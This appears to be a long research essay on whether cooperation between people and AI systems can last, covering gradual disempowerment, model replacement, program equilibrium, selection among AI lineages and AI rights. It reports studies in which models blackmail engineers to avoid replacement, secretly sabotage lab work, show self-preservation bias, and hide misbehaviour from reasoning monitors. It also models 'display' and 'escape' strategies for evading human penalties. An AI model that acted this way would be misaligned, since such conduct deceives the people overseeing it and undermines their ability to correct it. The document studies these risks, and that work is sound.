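People could lose their leverage even if no AI bargains against them or tries to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately as consumers and voters, but also just by doing the work. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

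In the United States, workers have long received about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers. They would also have less to gain by striking. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions might lose to competitors that didn't, so even managers who disliked the change could find it hard to resist.

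Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well on welfare payments or investments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. The milder outcome could be hard to notice because incomes might keep rising.

This argument is about institutions and Lo and Zhao's is about AI lineages, but in both, once people are no longer necessary, helping them uses resources and brings no advantage. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough, because a company could use perfectly obedient AI to replace its workers.

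In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks they account for feedback that makes the problem worse but not for feedback that could slow it, such as political movements against AI. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done.

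This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the natural end of current trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they reply that companies profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because a general strike is a much weaker threat once businesses have replaced their workers.

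People may also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants distort their users' judgement and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values. Someone measuring only how much AI depends on human labour would miss this drift, because people would still do part of the work.

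*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for calling such a loss permanent. People must have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, which growing automation alone does not show. A country that let AI run its tax office could still reverse the decision if it had officials who knew how to do the work. But if nobody had learned the job for forty years, parliament could vote to put people back in charge and still have no one qualified to appoint.

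## How do modification and replacement of an AI system affect cooperation with it?

For now, developers have far more power over AI systems than the systems have over them. A developer can retrain a model, run thousands of copies of it, restore an earlier version or retire it, and no employer can do these things to an employee. These powers make long-term bargains hard to keep, because the AI system may be gone next month or have different goals by then.

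### Who is the AI party?

Suppose a newer version replaces the software team's coding model. Whether this ends the relationship depends on whom, or what, the team was dealing with. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a user sees one name and one continuous conversation, while behind them there may be model parameters, temporary processes, stored memories, hidden instructions and several separate calls to a model. There are at least four ways to say who the AI party is:

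| The AI party | How long the relationship can last | Effect of replacing the model |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Until the conversation stops | Ends it, unless the new model carries on in the same character |
| A model | As long as someone runs its parameters | Ends it, or suspends it if the parameters survive |
| A lineage | As long as the model family has successors | Continues it |
| The developer | As long as the company stays in business | Continues it, as when a firm changes its staff |

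Philosophers have defended even the shortest-lived of these. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character a person talks to emerges from their exchange with the model and isn't located inside it.

Natural selection acts on a lineage of models, regardless of what any one model expects for itself. But if a model reasons about its own future before it acts, its behaviour may depend on what it thinks it is.

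Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned that they were their parameters, a single running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues said what would end this "self" but expressed no wish to preserve it. The researchers then proposed to shut each version down, delete its parameters and give its work to another system. On average, the models approved this at the following rates:

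| What the model had learned that it was | Replacement by an identical copy | Replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added training) | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| One running process | 11% | 5% |

In Hao and Ho's experiments, models that could regard a copy as themselves mostly accepted being replaced by it, while those that identified with a single process rejected almost any replacement. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and each version was trained only once, so we don't know whether real agents would act this way.

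A model that identifies with its model family may have more reason to protect the family's reputation, but it may also try to shape the family. In one scenario, models could decide how to configure their own successor. Models without added training made the successor follow the operator in 96 per cent of responses. Models that identified with their family did so in only 43 per cent of responses, and in 48 per cent they trained the successor as their own continuation.

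### Replacement in the repeated game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a party has reason to cooperate if the continuation probability is at least one third. Replacement and retraining make it less likely that cooperation today will bring any reward tomorrow. If the successor is a stranger to the old relationship, the condition becomes

*w* × (chance of escaping replacement) × (chance that the record survives) ≥ *c* / *b*.

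The record belongs in this formula even though the game can continue without it. Once retraining has erased the record, a party that defected is treated the same as one that cooperated, so interactions after that point give a party no reason to cooperate now.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the continuation probability is 0.9, and that before each new round there is a 40 per cent chance of replacement and a 40 per cent chance that retraining erases the record. The product, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, is just below the threshold of one third. Until the model or the record disappears, the model's expected payoff is 2.96 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Without these risks, the expected payoff from cooperating would be 20. Either risk alone would leave the product at 0.54, which is above the threshold.

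The risk of modification or replacement also affects the human's incentives, because a person has little to lose by breaking a promise to a model that will be gone, or will have forgotten the promise, by their next interaction.

### What successors inherit

Successors usually have something in common with the AI systems they replace. They may inherit goals, memory or reputation, and each of these restores a different part of the incentive to cooperate.

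When a new model replaces an old one, the old model's reputation affects how people treat the new one. The old model has a reason to care about this if its successor shares its goals, because the successor can use people's support to pursue them. A model that plans ahead will cooperate for its successor's sake only if the two share both a reputation and goals. Selection can favour cooperation even if the old model doesn't care about its successor, provided that money goes to model families with good reputations and successors inherit the behaviour that earned those reputations. Memory matters more for how people behave, since a successor that knows people broke a promise can respond to it.

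If half of all successors in the example inherit both goals and reputation, the chance that a replacement cuts off the future gains from cooperation falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The calculation is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, which is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile again.

Reputation supports cooperation only if it is accurate. If a developer changes a model's behaviour but keeps its name, customers may trust the new version because of what the old one did. A developer can also rename a distrusted model so that its record no longer counts against it or its successors.

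### Four inequalities

A developer can change what a model values, as well as limit how many copies of it run or offer it payment. If retraining makes the model value a human's gain at more than a third of an equal gain of its own, then by its own values it does better to give up 1 unit so that a human gains 3, even if nobody returns the favour.

Modifying an AI system may be the most direct way to make it cooperate, but doing so weakens any bargain with it. A developer that has promised a model something in return for its help could later retrain the model to want less. Training can also make a model want more. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, a help-desk assistant argued for its survival during an account migration.

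Rollback, the restoration of an earlier version, takes away much of the AI's power to retaliate. If a developer breaks a promise and the model responds by working badly, the developer can return to a version from before the dispute, which will start by cooperating again. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9 and the developer can undo retaliation 70 per cent of the time. The threat of retaliation then has a weight of only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 in the developer's decision. This is below the threshold of one third, so a self-interested developer does better by breaking the promise. Users have a weaker power to undo retaliation, because they can close a chat and open another.

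Rollback can't recover a secret a model has already leaked, and it doesn't stop customers from leaving a company they think behaves badly. It could also encourage a model to act early and in secret, since open retaliation would achieve little.

Repeated testing gives the developer a third advantage. The developer can put copies of a model in the same situation a thousand times, and each copy responds as if for the first time. If a model would do a job for any share of the proceeds above 20 per cent, the developer can find this out by trying different offers on different copies and then offer 21 per cent. The model can't experiment on the developer in the same way.

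Testing can also justify trust. If a model never defects in 300 independent tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it defects less than 1 per cent of the time in situations of that kind. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell them apart. Information about tests may reach later models through their training data, even if no copy retains a memory of taking one. For this reason, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, experimented on models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the test used.

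The developer's promises are hard for an AI to check. It often learns of a promise only from text it is given, and researchers write fictional promises and threats into their tests. Suppose a model loses 1 unit of value by keeping its side of a deal and receives 3 if the developer's promise is genuine. It should rely on the promise only if the chance that it is genuine is above one in three. Each fictional promise that a model learns about makes real ones a little less credible. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that what a model says in an interview about its retirement may depend on whether it trusts the company and believes the interview is legitimate.

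### Cooperation in a single meeting

An AI that developers can inspect and copy may have a weak bargaining position, but inspection can also make trust possible without repeated interaction. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player in a game submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes a choice. As *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains, the programs are in equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own program.

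Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the coding example. One simple program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, even though they will never meet again.

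This program is fragile, because changing a single character in one copy would make the two copies defect against each other. A more robust program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this more robust program seem unable to cooperate, since each must first prove that the other will.

However, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that the programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The argument uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. "We will both cooperate" is such a statement, because the programs cooperate if they find a proof of it. Critch and colleagues also stress that many outcomes in such games are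 counterintuitive, so full visibility doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs incomplete information about which program they were facing, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removed. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent sure that it faced a program it would choose to cooperate with. The only equilibria at a transparency of 47 per cent were mutual defection, but at 48 per cent full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When the required certainty was raised to 100 per cent, cooperation needed complete transparency.

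The exact threshold depends on which eight programs the study included. Some results also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but full cooperation still emerged at high transparency under the opposite assumption.

Nobody can read a human's decision procedure in this way, but cooperation is sometimes still possible. Suppose the human acts first and can see that the AI will return help with help and refusal with refusal. The human gets 2 by helping and 0 by refusing, so they help. If the AI has to act first, it needs to predict what the human will do, and its own transparency doesn't make that possible.

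Modification can undo the benefits of inspecting an AI system. If a bank inspects a model on Monday and the developer changes it on Wednesday, the inspection is weak evidence about the model the bank will deal with on Friday. To rely on inspection, the bank needs some assurance that it is still dealing with the version it inspected.

Current language models are far less readable than these small programs. A developer can see all of a model's parameters but can't work out from those billions of numbers what the model will do in each new situation. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before their theory applies to such models, and they hope that tools for interpreting a model's internal computations will help. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic has used one such tool, Natural Language Autoencoders, to investigate how and why models misbehave.

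A model's written reasoning is easier to read but not always reliable. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat it cautiously in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. People therefore still judge most models by how they behave in tests.

### How models react to replacement

In 2025, Anthropic studied what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which AI models working as agents turned against the organisations that deployed them. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement.

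Anthropic tested 16 models and reported, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the model replacing it did not share its values. This fits the idea that a successor with the same goals partly continues the cooperative relationship. Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue its case by ethical means, but it misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical options.

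Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. Kutasov and colleagues investigated which kinds of training reduce such behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, on average, across three tests covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, it still misbehaved 15 per cent of the time. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

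A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI never faced temptation itself and only advised a user about an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement. But a near-perfect score on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The reason for the original blackmail is also unclear. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. If they are right, the experiment is weak evidence that the model had a lasting wish to survive, though a model that mistook a real office for a story could still do harm.

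Lynch and colleagues studied newer models in 2026. In one scenario, an AI agent worked in a simulated AI laboratory whose staff were about to remove some of a model's capacity for introspection, although the agent had objected. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 made one secret change, and the other ten models did neither. Several models interfered without permission but told the staff.

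The researchers warn that they were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario to provoke some of the models, so the rates are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

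In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model answered twice given the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Thirteen models contradicted themselves in more than 40 per cent of cases, opposing the change as the old system and supporting it as the new one. The rate was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

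A model could score high by playing whatever role it was given, and a low score is ambiguous too. When the researchers used real model names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it, which suggests deference more than good judgement.

The models were more willing to accept a successor from their own family. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 per cent, although Claude had the stronger results. In the original test, telling a Qwen model that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced its rate of self-contradiction from 77 to 68 per cent. In a version of Qwen that reasons before answering, the rate fell from 33 to 17 per cent, but this rate already varied by about 15 points between runs.

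Even a clear refusal to shut down can have an innocent explanation, such as conflicting instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised this possibility when they criticised an earlier report of models resisting shutdown, which Migliarini and colleagues mention.

### How quickly do developers replace models?

Anthropic retired seven Claude models between January and August 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Opus 3 had been available for about 22 months and Opus 4.1 for a year. In September, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 14 months after its release. The company gives customers at least 60 days' notice and typically sets the earliest possible retirement date a year after release.

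The effect of replacement on cooperation depends on how often the parties meet. If a model lasts a year and a team uses it every day, the chance of replacement before the next meeting averages about 0.3 per cent, which hardly changes a continuation probability of 0.9. If the team makes a new agreement once a year, it will probably face a different model each time, and cooperation will depend almost entirely on what the successor inherits. When Anthropic retires a Claude model, it recommends another Claude model as the replacement, which makes it easier for the family's reputation to carry over.

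Customers know in advance when a model will be retired. But Migliarini and colleagues note that companies may also update models without telling users, who can then keep trusting a model because of an earlier version's record.

### Promises to retired models

If a model is given only a retirement date, it has nothing to gain from cooperating beyond that point. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of all models publicly released or in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised these steps as going beyond any he had seen at other AI companies, though he thought much remained to be done.

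In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a support page.

Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months. The company has not promised to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running.

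Keeping a model's parameters makes retirement reversible, which may give the model less reason to resist it. But a stored model exchanges no help with people, so preservation doesn't continue the relationship. The promise also applies whether or not a model was helpful, so it gives a lineage no advantage for having helped people. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is support without targeting. Anthropic's exception for Opus 3 is closer to targeting, since the company chose that model partly because many users loved it and because it was Anthropic's most aligned model when released.

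## Does cooperation established by developers' control last after control ends?

While people own the computers, developers select AI systems much as farmers select crops. They decide which lineages grow by choosing which systems to deploy, keep running or retire, which successors to fund and how many copies to run. This control could make AI systems helpful even where nothing else in the situation favours helping. Lo and Zhao ask what such control selects for and what happens when it stops.

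### How strong should a penalty be?

In the model, people evaluate AI instances and penalise those they judge to be self-directed. A penalty of 0.3 means an instance has 30 per cent fewer successors, perhaps because its developer limits its deployment or gives it less computing power. This part of the model leaves out shocks and rewards.

If evaluators never make mistakes, a self-directed instance loses the penalty and an aligned one loses only the cost of helping. Selection then favours helping whenever the penalty is larger than the cost. But real evaluators do make mistakes, and a system can avoid a penalty without helping anyone. Lo and Zhao therefore compare four inherited types:

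- A *self-directed* system escapes the penalty only when evaluators mistake it for an aligned one.
- A *compliant* system really helps people and pays the cost of doing so. Evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake.
- A *display* system doesn't help, but spends resources on looking as if it does, and so avoids the penalty.
- An *escape* system spends resources on replicating outside the channels that people control, which also avoids the penalty.

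Suppose that helping costs 0.10 of a system's resources, display costs 0.15 and escape costs 0.20, and that evaluators misjudge one system in ten. With *π* for the penalty, *c* for the cost of helping and *ε* for the error rate, the types have the following numbers of successors, as fractions of what a self-directed system would have without any penalty:

| Type | Formula | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
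|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π* | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | 1 − cost of display | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | 1 − cost of escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones only if the penalty is above

*c* / (1 − 2*ε* + *cε*),

which is about 0.123 here. They outgrow display and escape systems only if the penalty is below

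(cost of display or escape, whichever is less, − *c*) / (*ε*(1 − *c*)),

which is about 0.556. The upper limit exists because a harsher penalty also hurts the compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, while display systems never pay it. Past a certain point, the risk of a wrongful penalty makes honest help a worse bargain than pretence.

Better evaluation widens the range at both ends, because fewer self-directed systems slip through and fewer compliant ones suffer by mistake. With the other numbers unchanged, the formulas give these ranges:

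| Error rate | Penalties under which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| 5% | Anything above 0.110 |
| 10% | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.161 to 0.278 |
| 30% | None |

A developer who can't improve its evaluations could still try to reduce the payoff from pretence. If pretence lowered the payoff by 0.20, as escape does, compliance would prevail at every penalty above 0.123.

The example assumes that looking helpful takes more effort than being helpful. This is plausible where people can easily check the result, since the easiest way to appear to have fixed a bug is often to fix it. It is less plausible for a long report that nobody will read closely. If looking helpful takes less effort than helping, no penalty in the model favours real help. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure,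 the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Competition may also discourage developers from evaluating well. In Eicher's simulations, better detection of models' true values reduced deceptive traits but also lowered the models' fitness, which Eicher calls "an economically destructive choice".

If systems that only display help win out while people are in control, the AI population looks aligned when it isn't. Lo and Zhao assume that a display passes the tests used for deployment but doesn't fool the people who later decide which systems to restore. The appearance of help would therefore vanish when the penalties ended, even though no system had changed its behaviour or planned to deceive anyone.

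### After control ends

Suppose instead that control worked and most systems really do help. Lo and Zhao call the end of control *decoupling*. After decoupling, a lineage's growth depends only on how people respond to AI systems, for example, whether they restore the helpful ones first after a failure.

Control can change how common each lineage is when control ends, but not which lineage does best afterwards. If people's responses favour an aligned share of 20 per cent, and a lineage with that share exists, the population's average eventually approaches 20 per cent, even if it was 95 per cent under control. If people's responses favour no help, the least aligned surviving lineage takes over.

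How quickly this happens is less clear, because two of Lo and Zhao's results seem to conflict. In the first, people support all AI systems equally, and helping leaves a fully aligned lineage with 5 per cent fewer successors than a self-directed one in each normal cycle. With 50 AI generations per human generation and very few shocks, the aligned lineage's size relative to the self-directed one falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value over one human generation. If the two lineages started out equal, the aligned one would then make up about 7 per cent of their total.

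The second result comes from simulations of 101 lineages that started at equal sizes, with aligned shares from 0 to 1. For 40 AI generations, people penalised self-directed behaviour by 0.3 and added a reward for helping. They then dropped both but kept directing restoration towards aligned instances. Over the next human generation (50 AI generations), the average aligned share was at least 0.87 in all three cases Lo and Zhao simulated, although selection favoured shares of only 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or about 12 to 45 human generations, to come within 0.05 of the favoured share.

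Targeting partly explains the difference because it keeps the favoured share above zero. But the first result compares two lineages, while the second is an average over a population that control had already filled with highly aligned lineages. We can see how much this matters in the earlier example, where shocks have a probability of 0.02, helping costs 0.10 and targeting is perfect.

Suppose that a reward of 0.10 exactly offsets the loss from helping while people are in control. A fully aligned lineage then loses nothing in a normal cycle. In a lineage with an aligned share of 20 per cent, the other four fifths of the instances each lose 30 per cent of their successors, so the lineage as a whole leaves 24 per cent fewer. If the two lineages start at the same size, the less aligned one is about 1/60,000 the size of the other after 40 normal cycles.

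When control ends, the advantage shifts to the less aligned lineage. Over 49 normal cycles and one shock, it grows 13-fold relative to the more aligned lineage, as fast as in Lo and Zhao's first result. But it starts so far behind that it needs more than four human generations to catch up, so rapid erosion can go unnoticed for about a century.

In the simulated case where selection favoured a share of 0.20, AI systems still devoted an average of nearly nine tenths of their activity to helping people decades after anyone had last penalised them for not doing so. This high average was left over from the period of control. Someone who watched only the average could easily conclude that the cooperation now sustained itself, which would be a dangerous mistake because selection favoured less than the one third that people needed.

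In the example, the less aligned lineage goes from 1/60,000 to about 1/4,600 of the other's size in the first human generation. This hardly changes the average, but comparing the two lineages' growth rates would show that the less aligned one is catching up.

Slow erosion gives people time to respond, but Lo and Zhao's model suggests that they should start directing support to helpful systems before control ends. If they start later, the aligned lineages first have to recover from their decline. Selection can't bring back a lineage that has disappeared, so a developer would have to train it again.

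### Could control simply continue?

Developers could keep control permanently, so that cooperation never has to last without it. This may be good policy, but it gives up on cooperation without designed incentives, because a permanent penalty is a designed incentive even if it is rarely used.

People may also find it hard to keep control. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to humans. People can stay able to manage without AI, which has a cost but protects them when AI fails, or they can rely on AI and avoid that cost. Selection favours a share of independent people equal to the probability of an AI failure in each human generation divided by the cost of independence, up to 100 per cent. The penalty humans can impose on AI systems is proportional to this share.

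Suppose that independence costs 0.3, helping costs an AI system 0.2, and people could impose a penalty of 0.5 if they were all independent. To make the penalty exceed the cost of helping, more than 40 per cent of them must be independent. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the outcome depends on how often AI fails:

| Chance of a failure in each AI generation | Chance of at least one in a human generation | Independent people | Penalty they can impose |
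|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 32% | 0.16 |

So more reliable AI leaves people less able to control it. The mechanism shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that only independent people have descendants when AI fails, and that independence spreads by inheritance. But a similar pressure could act on companies within a few years. A firm that keeps staff who can work without AI pays their salaries every year, but benefits from that ability only when its AI systems fail or need to be withdrawn.

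Control also has to cover every important AI system. Sanctions in Mohseni's sense include developers' choices about which systems to copy. If AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, a single insufficiently aligned variant with its own resources will eventually push the human share down to what people had before AI, or lower. One careless developer could therefore undo the work of several careful ones. A developer that publishes a model's parameters also gives up most of its control over other people's copies.

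### Do exact copies stay cooperative?

Another reply is that developers can copy a trained model exactly, unlike an animal. If a model is helpful and every copy has the same parameters, no mutation makes the copies less helpful.

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can favour only lineages that already exist. If every lineage has an aligned share of at least 60 per cent when control ends, and developers only make exact copies, the average share can't fall below 60 per cent. But if even one lineage is below 60 per cent at that point, exact copying preserves it too, and selection can make it more common.

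Harris proves a related result for AI systems that design their successors. If fitness has an upper limit and each system has some minimum chance of founding a lineage of exact copies, the population's fitness approaches the highest level it can reach. Without such copying, fitness can fall. Exact copying therefore helps preserve whatever earns a system more computing power, which may not be helpfulness.

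Developers also usually train each new model further rather than just copying the last one, and future systems may increasingly do this training themselves. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares populations that change only through selection with populations whose members also learn and pass on what they learned. The learners adapt faster when learning is effective enough, and those that also generate and test several variants of themselves adapt faster still. If helping people no longer brings any advantage, AI systems that learn in these ways could stop helping much sooner than a population of exact copies would.

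### Does trained behaviour survive further training?

Exact copying would matter less if trained dispositions survived changes to the AI model. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this with a simple model of an AI that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The AI counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice, and chooses the task with a probability roughly equal to the task's share of those rewards.

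Suppose that people have rewarded an AI 100 times for following a rule and never for breaking it, and that new training then rewards only finished tasks. The chance that the AI breaks the rule in a given round starts at about 1 per cent and reaches 50 per cent after 100 rounds, but the AI will probably break the rule at least once in the first 12. If people had rewarded it 1,000 times, the chance would take 1,000 rounds to reach 50 per cent, but the first violation would still probably come within 37. If 100 copies of the AI with 1,000 rewards faced the choice in each round, at least one would probably break the rule within four rounds.

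The protection depends on the AI's memory. If an AI moves a tenth of the way each round towards whatever its environment last rewarded, seven rounds reverse its disposition, however long people had trained it. Brennan and colleagues also trained five small neural networks, and only one came close to matching people's trade-offs. That network learned to predict which choice people would reward, and it kept training on its whole history.

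A developer might prefer to build in a prohibition that no later training could change. In the model, an AI with such a rule never breaks it, but also can't learn that the rule was wrong. If people reward the forbidden action one time in 20, the lineage dies out after an average of 20 such situations. It is also unclear how to give a language model such a rule, because further training can change any of its parameters.

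Experiments with language models suggest that the stage of training at which a model learns a behaviour affects whether the behaviour lasts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how discussion of AI in a model's pre-training text affects its later behaviour. The effects lasted through the training that turns a model into an assistant and through further fine-tuning meant only to improve its abilities. The researchers looked for a return to earlier behaviour and didn't find one.

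*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Both had been fine-tuned for alignment, but one had first gone through an extra stage of training based on a written specification of how it should behave. After both were trained further on harmless, unrelated data, the version with the extra stage lost much less of its trained behaviour. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

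Deliberate attempts to make a model worse are a harder test. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that training a model in beneficial traits made its alignment more persistent under harmful prompts and fine-tuning. The comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

These experiments show that some trained behaviour can survive a further round of training, but a lineage of models may go through dozens. If each round removed 1 per cent of the remaining behaviour and nobody restored it, about 61 per cent would be left after 50 rounds, or about 8 per cent if each round removed 5 per cent. A loss of 1 per cent would be hard to detect in a single experiment. The experiments also leave out competition between versions, in which developers might build on whichever version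 earned more money, even if it had kept less of the trained behaviour.

Persistence isn't always good for people. *Alignment Pretraining* found that models generally kept the level of misalignment they had when further fine-tuning began. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky". Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, yet some of the model's decisions resist legitimate instructions from the organisation using it, and in some conditions fine-tuning made this resistance worse. A developer who wanted to correct a mistake in an earlier model's training might therefore find that the mistake had persisted more than its helpful behaviour.

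## Does lasting cooperation need contracts, rights or other institutions?

If people can't rely on training or permanent control to keep AI systems helpful, they could try enforceable contracts, which they already use with strangers. A customer will pay a distant seller in advance because a court can make the seller deliver the goods or refund the money. The customer doesn't have to trust the seller or expect to deal with them again. AI systems have no such arrangement with people, since an AI can't own what someone pays it or sue a person who breaks a promise.

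In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have. They argue that without such rights, humans and advanced AI will probably end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off.

### Why each side might attack

Salib and Goldstein's argument is about AI systems that want some things people don't, can plan around people's reactions, and are strong enough that either side might win a fight. They think today's models are too weak to fit this description.

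Suppose a company's AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals. The company would rather run one that shares 80 per cent, so it will retrain or delete the first one, and the law protects the company's right to do so. An AI that foresees this can pursue its own goals only by stopping the company. Police and governments would side with the company, so the AI has a reason to disable them too, and people who foresee that have a reason to strike first.

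In the model, each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

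This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

This is a stronger case against undesigned cooperation than the one-shot game with the coding model, because reciprocity can't help. In an ordinary repeated game, a party that defects loses the other's help later. Here, a successful attacker takes what the other side had and leaves nobody to retaliate. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help either, since it already expects people to shut it down.

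### Why a right not to be harmed would change little

If the law forbade owners to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, owners could still make it work for them all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change.

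This peace depends on the exact payoffs. To keep it, humans must give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, so the two need more than 4,000 to divide. If the total is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The peace also requires people to keep exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it would gain more by attacking them.

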